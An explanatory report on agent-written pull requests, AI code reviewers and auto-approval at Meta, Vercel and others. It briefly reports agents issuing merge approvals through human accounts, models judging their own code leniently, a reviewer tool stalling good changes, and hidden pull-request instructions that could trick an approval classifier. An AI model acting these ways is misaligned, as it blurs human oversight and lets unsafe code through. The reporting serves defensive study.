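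Projects differ widely in how readily they accept agents' changes. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects that had merged a larger share of earlier agent-generated pull requests accepted more of agents' performance fixes, with acceptance rising from 33% to 84% as that share increased. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* compared agents' changes with human ones in the same 280 projects. Projects differed in how readily they rejected both, but the variance between projects was about 2.4 times as large for agents' changes. Knowing the project therefore helps more in predicting whether an agent's change will be rejected than whether a person's will.

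The mix of agents can reverse a result. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) compared agent-generated pull requests that credited a co-author with those that didn't. Overall, 53.8% of the co-authored pull requests merged, compared with 79.8% of the others. But most of the pull requests without a co-author came from Codex, which had a high merge rate and rarely credited one. Among Copilot's pull requests, the merge rate was 41 percentage points higher for those with a co-author, and among Devin's it was 34 points higher. These advantages faded once the analysis accounted for the project and the structure of the pull request, so neither comparison shows that co-authorship helps or hurts.

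Some of the differences between agents are probably real. In *Merged, Not Measured*, library projects accepted 87% of Codex's performance fixes and 68% of Copilot's, but only 9% of Devin's. However, the Devin figure is based on 11 fixes, and the agents mostly worked in different libraries. Few projects allow a direct comparison, since only 62 of the 958 in the sample that Dautovi and Wu scored had pull requests from more than one agent. Even within a project, people may give one agent easier tasks than another.

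### Who merged, edited and wrote the change

The person who asked an agent for a pull request is often the one who merges it, so an acceptance rate may not reflect independent judgment of the agent's work. Yoshioka and colleagues found that, among merged pull requests, submitters had merged 77.5% of the agent-generated ones themselves, compared with 57.6% of the human ones.

Who opens and merges the pull request helps to explain why Codex does so well. In *Merged, Not Measured*, developers who used Codex, Cursor or Claude Code merged their own agent's work in 81–95% of cases. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so another account has to merge them. Developers who submit an agent's work themselves can also discard bad attempts before opening a pull request, so those failures are not counted. Copilot opens its own pull request after someone assigns it an issue (*Security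 in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026), so its failures are more likely to be on record.

Self-merging is normal in a one-person project, but it's often very fast. Of 306 self-merged performance fixes, developers merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those had no written human comment. One was a 19-line change to wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying sound in a browser. The change was meant to store the result of a calculation so that zooming wouldn't repeat it. The owner merged it after four minutes. The code checked the stored copy but never recorded which audio it came from, so the program kept repeating the calculation for decoded audio.

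The account name on a merge doesn't always show who acted. At the fintech startup studied in *Who Approved This?*, agents issued approval and merge commands through human accounts. The researchers could find these commands in the agents' transcripts, but couldn't tell from the transcripts who had decided to issue them.

Hidden human edits cause the opposite problem. If a reviewer repairs a change and then merges it, the agent gets credit for a success it didn't achieve alone. Peralta and colleagues could identify the 28 cases in which reviewers added their own commits, but nobody can count the repairs that submitters made before opening a pull request.

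AIDev's human group also contains agent-written code. When Duma and colleagues checked its 6,618 supposedly human pull requests, they removed 1,044, or 16%, as the work of bots or AI agents. They searched for telltale names and words, so they would have missed any agent that left no trace. Other studies, including the one that reported the 82.6% acceptance rate for people, used this group without removing such pull requests. Mixing agents' work into the human group tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

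### Old models and better comparisons

Most of these papers appeared in 2026 but describe agents from 2025. AIDev's smaller set ends in July 2025, and Watanabe and colleagues' sample in April. Current agents are far more capable and probably submit fewer broken fixes. Duplicates, unexplained closures and self-merges depend more on how people work, so better models won't necessarily make them less common.

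Better models may not raise acceptance rates much, because people give them harder tasks. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the monthly acceptance rate for performance fixes varied between 53% and 69% from May to October 2025.

A team can compare current agents by running its own trial, assigning similar tasks to the agents at random, having someone other than the submitter decide on each change, and recording every human edit. The trial would need to be fairly large. With 50 tasks per agent, the team would probably notice a gap as wide as 82% versus 58%, but chance could easily hide a difference of 10 points.

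## Using AI reviewers alongside people

An AI reviewer is a language-model tool that reads a pull request and comments on it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 93% of respondents had seen a review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot carries out more than one in five code reviews on the site. In November, Anthropic released a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Some AI reviewers can also approve changes, but most only advise the person who decides.

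### How a change becomes a set of comments

An AI reviewer starts by collecting the changed lines and anything that helps to interpret them, such as the task, related code and the team's instructions for reviewers. For example, the first version of the online shop's return button counted 30 days from the wrong date and duplicated an existing function. The reviewer needs the task to determine that the 30 days should run from delivery, and the rest of the codebase to find the existing function.

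AI review tools differ in how much context they collect. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Atlassian built and uses on its own code. The tool gives the model the change, the pull request's title and description, the linked Jira issue and Atlassian's review guidelines. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial tool, also maps how parts of the code depend on each other, runs more than 25 code scanners and stores developers' earlier corrections.

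The model then goes through the change and writes candidate comments. Some tools make several passes, or give the same change to several reviewers and merge their findings. GitHub has rebuilt Copilot's reviewer this way, with eight reviewers at the highest setting, according to the Korean news report *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026). More passes can find more faults, though some developers Newman and colleagues interviewed noticed that different agents sometimes raised the same faults.

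For the return button, the candidate comments might be about the wrong date, the duplicate function, an order that can't exist and a missing blank line. A filter should remove the last two. RovoDev has two filters. A language model checks that each comment fits the code, and a smaller model, trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments, predicts whether developers would act on it. The tool posts the remaining comments, an average of about two per pull request.

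In tests on past pull requests, the second filter raised the share of comments that landed close to a human reviewer's comment by 20 percentage points, while the fact-checking filter made little difference. But such a filter learns the habits of the teams it was trained on. Its precision fell when Atlassian extended the tool to all its repositories, and recovered only after Atlassian retrained it on about 53,000 comments instead of 10,000.

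### Before, beside or after the human review

| When the AI reviewer runs | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | The submitter can fix faults before a colleague reads the code | The submitter has to sort good comments from bad ones alone |
| Beside the human reviewer | The reviewer gets a summary and a list of possible faults | The comments clutter the page and may steer the reviewer |
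| After the human review | The reviewer's first reading is independent | A late finding may mean another round of review |

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents had used AI review before submission or seen others use it. Using it at this stage spares the human reviewer most of the noise. *Agentic Code Review in the Terminal* (2026) examined tools that work at this stage and found that they gained precision but spent a lot of effort exploring the code and checking their findings.

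A team can combine these options. The submitter runs the tool first, then the reviewer reads the change without any AI comments and sees a second AI review only after finishing. This costs more than a single run, so it makes most sense for high-risk changes.

### How much a flag tells the reviewer

Suppose a team submits 100 changes, and 20 of them have a serious fault. An AI reviewer flags 32 changes:

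| | Serious fault | No serious fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 12 of 32, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of faulty changes that the tool flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Of the 68 changes without a flag, 8 are faulty, or about 12%, and a reviewer who skips all 68 will miss them.

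A stricter filter usually raises precision but lowers recall. If the tool flagged only 8 of the faulty changes and 4 sound ones, its precision would rise to 67%, but its recall would fall to 40%.

Precision also depends on how many changes are faulty. The original tool flags 60% of faulty changes and 25% of sound ones. If submitters prepared their work better and only 5 changes in 100 were faulty, it would flag 3 of those and about 24 sound ones, so only 11% of its flags would be right. A team may therefore see a larger share of false alarms from its AI reviewer simply because its code has improved.

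Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because vendors have mostly tested their own tools on their own data and come out first, as Jai points out in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. Jai's company, DeepSource, is one of them. One outside test comes from the company Martian, which judges AI reviewers by how developers behave in real pull requests. CodeRabbit led it in March 2026 with an F1 score of 51.2%, according to its own announcement, Nakatsugawa (2026), in *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*. F1 combines the two measures:

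F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tool in the example would score about 46%.

In October, GitHub published an open benchmark for AI code reviewers. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes it as built on representative GitHub pull requests, with an answer key drawn from several sources. Using several sources matters because a key based only on human reviewers' comments would penalize a tool for finding a real bug they had missed. GitHub also sells an AI reviewer, so it has a stake in the results.

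송 reports that in Copilot's new design, mixing models from different companies raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% on a budget of $3. The mix still missed about a third of the critical bugs, and the share caught is a measure of recall, which doesn't count false alarms.

### What developers do with AI comments

Studies of real projects usually measure whether developers act on a comment. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) measured this for people and 16 AI reviewers in 300 open-source projects. They collected 278,790 conversations from 2022 to November 2025, each about specific lines of code, and used a language model to sort the opening comments by type.

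More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers also tried to understand the change, mostly by asking questions, in 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agent-written code. Another 4–6% of their comments shared knowledge, for example by pointing to a file that showed how the project handled something.

In the same study, developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 human suggestions that included replacement code and 16.6% of the 88,011 such suggestions from AI reviewers. That is about 14,500 adopted suggestions from people and 14,600 from AI reviewers. The AI reviewers made about six suggestions for each one adopted, while people made fewer than two.

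A suggestion can be useful even if the developer doesn't adopt it. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that people had replied to. Developers had fixed the problem another way in 24.0% of them, while the suggested code was wrong in 28.7%.

The comparison has two major limitations. People and tools reviewed different changes, which may explain some of the difference. Only 928 of the 155,397 conversations started by AI reviewers were about agent-generated pull requests, and in 872 of those the agent was reviewing its own work. The study therefore gives little evidence about how well one company's AI reviewer checks the work of another's coding agent.

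Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, looked at developers' replies to CodeRabbit in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. The study covers only the 31,073 comments that got a reply, out of 332,693. Two of the researchers labelled a sample, and a language model labelled the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments that got a reply, rejected 56.3% and discussed the other 7.3% with colleagues. The true rejection rate could be lower, because someone who agrees with a comment may just fix the code, while someone who disagrees is more likely to explain why. Many of the unanswered comments may also have been ignored.

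| Comments studied | What counted as success | AI | People | Evaluating their own product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions in 300 open-source projects | The merged code moved closer to the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% | No |
| CodeRabbit comments with a reply | The developer accepted the comment | 36.4% | No figure | No, though one researcher also worked on RovoDev |
| RovoDev comments at Atlassian | The developer resolved the issue in the next commit | 38.7% | 44.45% | Yes |

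Much of the variation in the AI column probably comes from differences in definitions. Atlassian's tool also has a filter trained to predict the same outcome that its researchers measured, and both of its percentages come from a single week in July 2025. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) instead measures whether someone on the project marked the discussion as resolved, which people can also do to dismiss a comment they disagree with.

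### Faster merges

The best-known evidence that AI review saves time is also Atlassian's. From January to July 2025, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared 43,633 pull requests that had RovoDev comments with 42,981 from the same group of repositories that had none. Those with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours from opening to completion, 30.8% less than the 20.73 hours for those without. They also had 35.6% fewer human comments, averaging 2.87 instead of 4.45.

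RovoDev comments only when something passes its filters, rather than at random, so the two groups may contain different kinds of change. As a check, the researchers followed the company's weekly figures for a year before the tool became widely available and 24 weeks afterwards. Both measures fell significantly, so differences between the groups are less likely to be the only explanation. But this check had no comparison group without the tool, so any other change at Atlassian around that time could have contributed.

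All of the paper's authors have ties to Atlassian, and they present the drop in human comments as a lighter workload. The drop could equally mean that people were looking less closely. The paper doesn't report how many faults escaped review, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

Independent evidence on speed is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. Each project moved from human review to early language-model reviewers, then to agents that can look up code and run tools.

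| How the project adopted AI review | Days per thousand changed lines, before AI | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Little at first, then agents quickly | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Early language-model tools heavily, then agents | 5.4 | 5.3 (no significant change) |

Dividing review time by the number of lines changed makes large changes look quick to review. If a 500-line change and a 1,000-line change both take two days, the first counts as four days per thousand lines and the second as two. In the first two groups of projects, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so some of the apparent gain may come from dividing by size.

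The order of comments also seemed to matter. In those two groups, reviews that an agent started were faster than human-only reviews, but reviews in which an agent assisted were not. That may be because people called on the agent when they were already having trouble with a change.

The paper also concludes that review quality didn't improve, but its measure of quality is weak because it only counts warning signs in the process, such as a very large change or a missing description. At least one sign appeared in 69–76% of human-only reviews and 78–94% of those involving AI, mainly because of a rule against the same reviewer handling half or more of an author's pull requests. A tool that comments on every pull request automatically breaks that rule. The higher rate is a reasonable warning about relying on one tool, but it doesn't show that more defects got through.

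### Why reviewers can still be overloaded

Newman and colleagues found that 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made reviewing faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't.

These findings are compatible with Atlassian's, because extra pull requests can use up the time that faster review saves. If AI cuts a review from 30 minutes to 24 but a reviewer's load grows from 20 pull requests a week to 30, their weekly review time still rises from 10 hours to 12.

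An AI tool can also help a pull request merge much sooner without saving the human reviewer much time. If the tool flags a fault within minutes, the submitter can fix it before a reviewer in another time zone starts work. The change may merge a day earlier, but the reviewer saves only the time needed to find the fault and write the comment.

The busiest people have the most reason to try AI review. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews alone could fill an eight-hour day. In a one-time survey, that person's use of AI would appear alongside a heavy workload even if the agent helped a great deal.

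### Noise and missing knowledge

Reviewers have to check AI comments before they can rely on them, and that takes up some of the time the tool saves. Respondents to the same survey said how often they ran into problems with AI review:

| Problem | At least half the time |
|---|---|
| AI missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
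| AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project | 32% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

Wrong comments can waste time, and they can also introduce new problems if submitters act on them. One interviewee described this happening with comments that looked plausible but made no sense. The risk is probably greater when a submitter passes comments straight to a coding agent, because the comments may go unchecked.

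Many bad comments come from a lack of knowledge about the project. CodeRabbit once warned that code for loading pages of results could loop forever. The developer replied that this couldn't happen because the server decides whether there is another page. Of the rejected comments Lin and colleagues studied, 43.3% raised a problem that didn't exist. Another 23.7% objected to something the developer had done on purpose, such as leaving out error handling in a prototype.

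CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years studied. Among rejected comments, the share that were invalid fell, while the share that conflicted with developers' intentions or preferences rose. Current models are stronger and probably make fewer technical mistakes, but even a very capable model has no access to decisions that nobody wrote down.

Teams can supply some of this knowledge in written instructions. Of Newman and colleagues' respondents, 55% had used instructions specific to a team or repository, or seen them used. The instructions need upkeep. One interviewee found that agents enforced documented decisions that people had never meant as strict rules. More background doesn't always help. Removing the pull request description or the Jira issue from RovoDev's input changed its results by no more than 3 percentage points, apparently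 because both were too general. Removing the review guidelines hurt the results more.

### Whether AI comments narrow what people look at

An AI reviewer helps most when a person still reviews the changes independently. In the example with 20 faulty changes, the tool finds 12. A person who reads everything and finds half of the faults, whether or not the tool has flagged them, catches 4 of the remaining 8, which brings the total to 16. If the same person opens only the flagged changes, the total can't exceed 12. That may still be more than the 10 they would find without the tool, so the team could see an improvement and not notice that it was missing at least 4 faults an independent review would have caught.

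People and AI reviewers seem to look at different things. In tests on 1,468 past pull requests at Atlassian, RovoDev made a comment matching a human reviewer's in both place and meaning in only 7% of them. Many of its other comments may have been useful, but with so little overlap, a person who follows only the tool's comments would probably miss much of what they would otherwise have raised.

There are signs that people inspect code less themselves when AI also reviews it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* found that agents took over the inspection in 75–95% of the pull requests where an agent started the review or several agents took part. The agents posted a summary, and a person answered with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57% used AI comments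 on a pull request to understand it or guide their attention, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI and not reviewed enough themselves. Respondents had found useful remedies for the other main problems with AI review, but had not found one for this problem.

These studies report observations and opinions, and none randomly varied whether reviewers saw AI comments. A reviewer who writes one short comment may have read the whole change. An experiment could test whether AI comments narrow reviewers' attention by giving all reviewers the same changes with several planted faults, showing half the reviewers AI comments about one fault, and counting how many of the other faults each group finds. Fewer finds in the group with AI comments would show that they do. A team could run a small version with its own reviewers. In the meantime, hiding AI comments until after the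 first reading is a simple precaution.

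## Letting software approve low-risk changes

At the company that set out to double its output, almost a third of pull requests merged without human review. Auto-approval, in which software approves a change for merging without a human, lets a team control which changes skip human review. The most detailed account comes from Adams and colleagues, who in May 2026 described Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review).

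Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, diffs per developer rose by 51%, and agents accounted for over 80% of the increase. Diffs landed by people also became about twice as long. Together, these figures suggest that each developer was producing about three times as much code. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

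### From an agent's change to a merge

Suppose a RACER runbook tells Meta's agent to delete functions that nothing uses any more, and the agent submits a diff that removes one.

RADAR first checks where the diff came from. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs caused no production incidents (serious failures in a live service) over the past 60 days, and people rarely reverted or rejected them. It must also have landed enough diffs for that record to be meaningful. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or deal with sensitive areas. It also excludes any runbook with a word like "test" in its name, so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised.

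RADAR next applies fixed exclusions. It won't approve a diff that touches open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) or code that needs additional reviews. These are simple rules, so a language model can't override them.

The diff then needs a low enough Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely it is to cause an incident. According to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026), Meta trained a version of its Llama language model on past diffs, each labelled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. A new diff's score is based on the probability the model assigns to the label 1.

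RADAR compares this score with a percentile threshold. At P20, the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores qualify, and at P50, half do. Because a percentile measures relative risk, the same share would still qualify if agents' changes all became more dangerous and Meta recalculated the ranking.

An AI reviewer then reads the code. It accepts the diff only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing dead code, formatting or adding tests, and the reviewer rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A diff with a suspected bug, a large structural change or an exposed password goes to a person.

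Finally, the diff has to pass checks by ordinary software, and RADAR waits for a set time before landing it. A person can still reject the diff during this delay, but nobody has to look at it.

### Different rules for different sources

| Source of the diff | Usual risk threshold | What Meta checks about the source | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed-rule code transformation | None | People approve the transformation once | None |
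| A transformation that uses a language model | P20 | People review how it is set up | None |
| A RACER runbook | P20, or P50 if Meta has put it on a list of proven runbooks | Its record over 60 days | 10 to 2,000 diffs |
| A person | P5 | Role, experience and on-call duties | None |

Changes made by fixed rules, such as replacing an old function name everywhere, also skip the AI reviewer. Each organisation within Meta can adjust the thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so much that it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

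The daily caps keep a single runbook from flooding the merge queue and limit the damage if a clean record turns out to be luck. After 300 diffs without an incident, a runbook's true incident rate could plausibly be as high as 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of diffs). That rate would mean one incident every ten days at 10 diffs a day, or 20 incidents a day at 2,000. Meta starts with low caps and raises them for runbooks with established safety records.

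The path for human-written diffs is stricter because a person's next diff could be almost anything, whereas a runbook repeats one kind of task, so its record gives some evidence about its next diff. Authors need a suitable role or more than 10 diffs in the past year, and must belong to an on-call rotation. If the diff passes, its author can land it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review too. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer before landing the diff.

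### What Meta reports

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, reviewing up to 25,000 in a day. The revert rate for RADAR-reviewed diffs was a third of the rate for other diffs, and the incident rate was a fiftieth.

The incident and revert rates are hard to interpret because they are shares of all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. If all the reverts and incidents came from diffs it landed, the rates per landed diff would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be just over half that of other diffs, and the incident rate about 1/31 of theirs. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, but this was the company's own judgment after the fact.

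Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review by 35%, and the median time from submission to closure by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the fall about 77%. They don't give the times, so readers can't check this interpretation.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. The researchers conclude that relaxing the threshold let more diffs through without reducing safety. However, they don't report the approval rate before the change or separate incident rates for before and after it.

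### Why the low incident rate doesn't show better review

RADAR approves changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. To see how much difference this makes, suppose 100 of 10,000 changes will cause an incident. As an example of what the risk score can do, Meta describes flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents:

| | Changes | Cause an incident | Incident rate |
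|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 40 | 0.44% |

The unflagged changes have about a thirteenth of the flagged group's incident rate, even if nobody reviews either group. A company that auto-approved the unflagged changes and had people review the rest could therefore report that auto-approved changes were much safer than human-reviewed ones, even if the software had found no bugs.

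Published tests of the score show a smaller but still considerable effect. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested several versions on past diffs at Meta. The best version caught about 42% of severe incidents when it flagged the riskiest 10% of diffs. The simpler model Meta then used caught 84.6% when it flagged the riskier half, so the safer half had about 18% of the riskier half's incident rate. RADAR uses the same cut-off for its proven runbooks, and its fixed exclusions and preference for simple clean-up reduce the risk further. Together, these filters could plausibly account for most of the fiftyfold difference, but nobody outside Meta has the data to check.

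Meta trained the score to predict incidents rather than reverts, and RADAR's advantage is much larger for incidents, which also fits this explanation.

A low score may also understate a change's risk once RADAR removes human review. Meta first used the score to let safer changes land during code freezes, when it otherwise holds back releases. Meta (2025) reports landing more than 10,000 changes this way during one event in 2024, with minimal disruption. At that time, Meta's changes normally went through human review before release, so the score reflected how often changes caused incidents after a person had checked them.

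### A fairer comparison at Vercel

Vercel let an agent approve low-risk pull requests in its largest codebase. The fairest published comparison of the results, by Phamous and colleagues, includes only changes that a classifier had labelled low-risk. None of the 671 that skipped human review led to a revert, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway.

The absence of reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes is reasonable evidence that skipping review did little immediate harm. It doesn't show that unreviewed changes were safer, because there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts even if both groups had the same true revert rate of 0.39%. Authors also chose when to ask for a review, and may have done so when they were less sure of a change.

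Vercel had hoped that people would use the time saved to review risky changes more carefully, and the results were mixed. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that Vercel classed as rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The one rollback connected to an incident involved a change that the classifier had correctly marked as high-risk and a person had approved.

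Other companies also report good results, but with weaker comparisons. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that software approves over 19% of the company's pull requests, and that AI-written backend code has a revert rate of 0.53%, compared with 5.39% for human-written code. But agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write may be unusually difficult. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports no production incidents after 500 AI approvals at the messaging company Customer.io, though the true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

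### When the author and approver make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer is less useful if it overlooks the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. For example, another copy of the model that built the online shop's return button might also count the 30 days from the order date and approve the mistake.

Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 40% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The figure stays at 40% if they always miss the same faults.

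*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Choosing a different company's model to review changes may therefore provide less independence than a team expects.

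One experiment suggests that a reviewer's skill matters at least as much as its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems, then review and correct each other's solutions or their own. The reviewing model couldn't run the code.

| Wrote the solution | Reviewed it | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
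|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Using a different model as the reviewer improved GPT-5.5's results but made Claude's worse. GPT-5.5 also fixed most of its own wrong solutions when it reviewed them, so having a model review its own work can help. However, the problems were short and self-contained, and the reviewers rewrote the code rather than deciding whether to approve it.

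In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But that combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

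*Broken by Default* (2026) measured how often models missed security flaws in their own code. The researchers asked models to look for security problems in 89 pieces of code the models had written, all with proven vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed the other 19, or 21.3%. An approver with a broader task might miss more.

A team should at least start the review in a new session. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models judged their own code more leniently when the review continued the conversation in which they had written it. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had much less effect.

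Some companies use several AI reviewers. Wang describes how Assembled runs OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code separately on each pull request, then has another agent apply the company's approval policy. The backup company Rewind tried requiring a review from a second vendor's tool as well, but dropped the requirement because the tool held up good changes by reporting that it couldn't review them (North, 2026, *Review is the bottleneck now*).

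Instructions hidden in a pull request could also cause an AI classifier to label a risky change as safe. Vercel removes invisible characters before its classifier reads a change and never auto-approves work from untrusted authors. It also gives the classifier no tools, so a successful attack could get a change approved but couldn't make it run commands.

### Starting with a trial

Vercel introduced auto-approval in three phases. First, the classifier labelled changes silently while Vercel spent about three weeks improving the classifier's instructions. Next, engineers could see the labels and report mistakes. In the third phase, the agent started approving low-risk changes.

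Rewind also ran a week-long trial and required its AI reviewer to agree with people at least 90% of the time before it could approve anything. Across the trial and the first week of live use, people agreed with about 99% of the approvals they checked. This is weak evidence that the tool catches bad changes, because people approve nearly all low-risk changes. At Vercel, they requested changes on only 0.9% of them, so a tool that approved every one would agree with people about 99% of the time. A better trial would include planted faults and past changes that caused incidents, and count how many the tool approves.

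The team also needs firm limits on what the software can approve. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes six conditions at Ona, which sells coding agents. A change must have fewer than 1,000 lines and must not affect databases, login code, audit logging, infrastructure or a format that programs use to exchange data. Authors can't classify their own changes, because they would have a reason to call them low-risk. For each of its codebases, Rewind used AI to suggest a list of files that always need human review, and people then corrected the list.

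Teams no longer have to build all of this themselves, but they still need to test a ready-made tool on their own code. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an approval option that is off unless an administrator turns it on. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now uses a system modelled on RADAR to approve some of its maintainers' changes.

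### Widening it without guessing

A team can test whether auto-approving more changes is safe by randomly selecting some eligible changes for human review, auto-approving the rest, and comparing the outcomes. Random selection avoids the main weakness of Vercel's comparison, in which authors chose which changes people reviewed.

Reverts of low-risk changes are rare, so a team would need nearly 6,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. At 400 pull requests a week, that would take more than half a year even if every one were low-risk. Smaller teams will therefore have to widen auto-approval cautiously, one kind of change at a time, and can learn more from closely reading a random sample than from waiting for reverts.

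Meta has enough changes for such a trial, and it has already run one on its riskiest changes. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned over 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5% either to normal review or to review with an additional recommended reviewer. The extra reviewer led to more comments and revisions, and the share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time increased by only 0.45%. A lower risk score doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents, but random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than RADAR's comparison with other diffs.

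### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before starting the trial, Vercel decided to stop it if the overall revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks rose above 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system.

The limit on overall reverts was too loose to protect low-risk changes by itself. With 58% of pull requests skipping review, and the revert rate for the rest unchanged, the rate among unreviewed ones would have had to reach about 6% to trigger the limit, roughly 16 times the rate for low-risk changes that people reviewed. Vercel also checked the revert rate of unreviewed changes against a separate 1% limit, which would have revealed a problem much sooner.

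After an incident, stopping one source of changes is often enough. Meta can pause auto-approval for only the kind of change that caused the incident. Rewind checks every incident for a link to an AI approval so it can trace a failure to the rule or reviewer that let the change through.

A team should also go back to a trial when it replaces the underlying model. Even a better model may approve different changes from the one the team tested, so the old model's record may not apply. Ona treats a new model as a change to its approval policy, so a senior manager has to agree to it.

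## Setting a policy on who must approve agent-written code

Teams that let software approve some changes still have to decide which changes a person must approve, who can approve them and who is responsible for failures. Few have settled these questions. Kerner reports that in a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, 14% of respondents said their organisation consistently applied clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisation applied its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said it left the decision to each team.

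### From human approval to no human review

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells teams in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to have a developer approve all AI-generated code. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) makes contributors to the widely used free operating system responsible for checking AI-assisted work before they submit it. The project's volunteers chose this policy from eight proposals in August. A proposed ban on such work lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144.

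*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton) describes a policy that bases review on risk. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that made human review optional, and *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the security company StrongDM that banned human review.

| Policy | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
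| A developer approves every change | OWASP | "Require explicit developer approval before merging any AI-generated code" |
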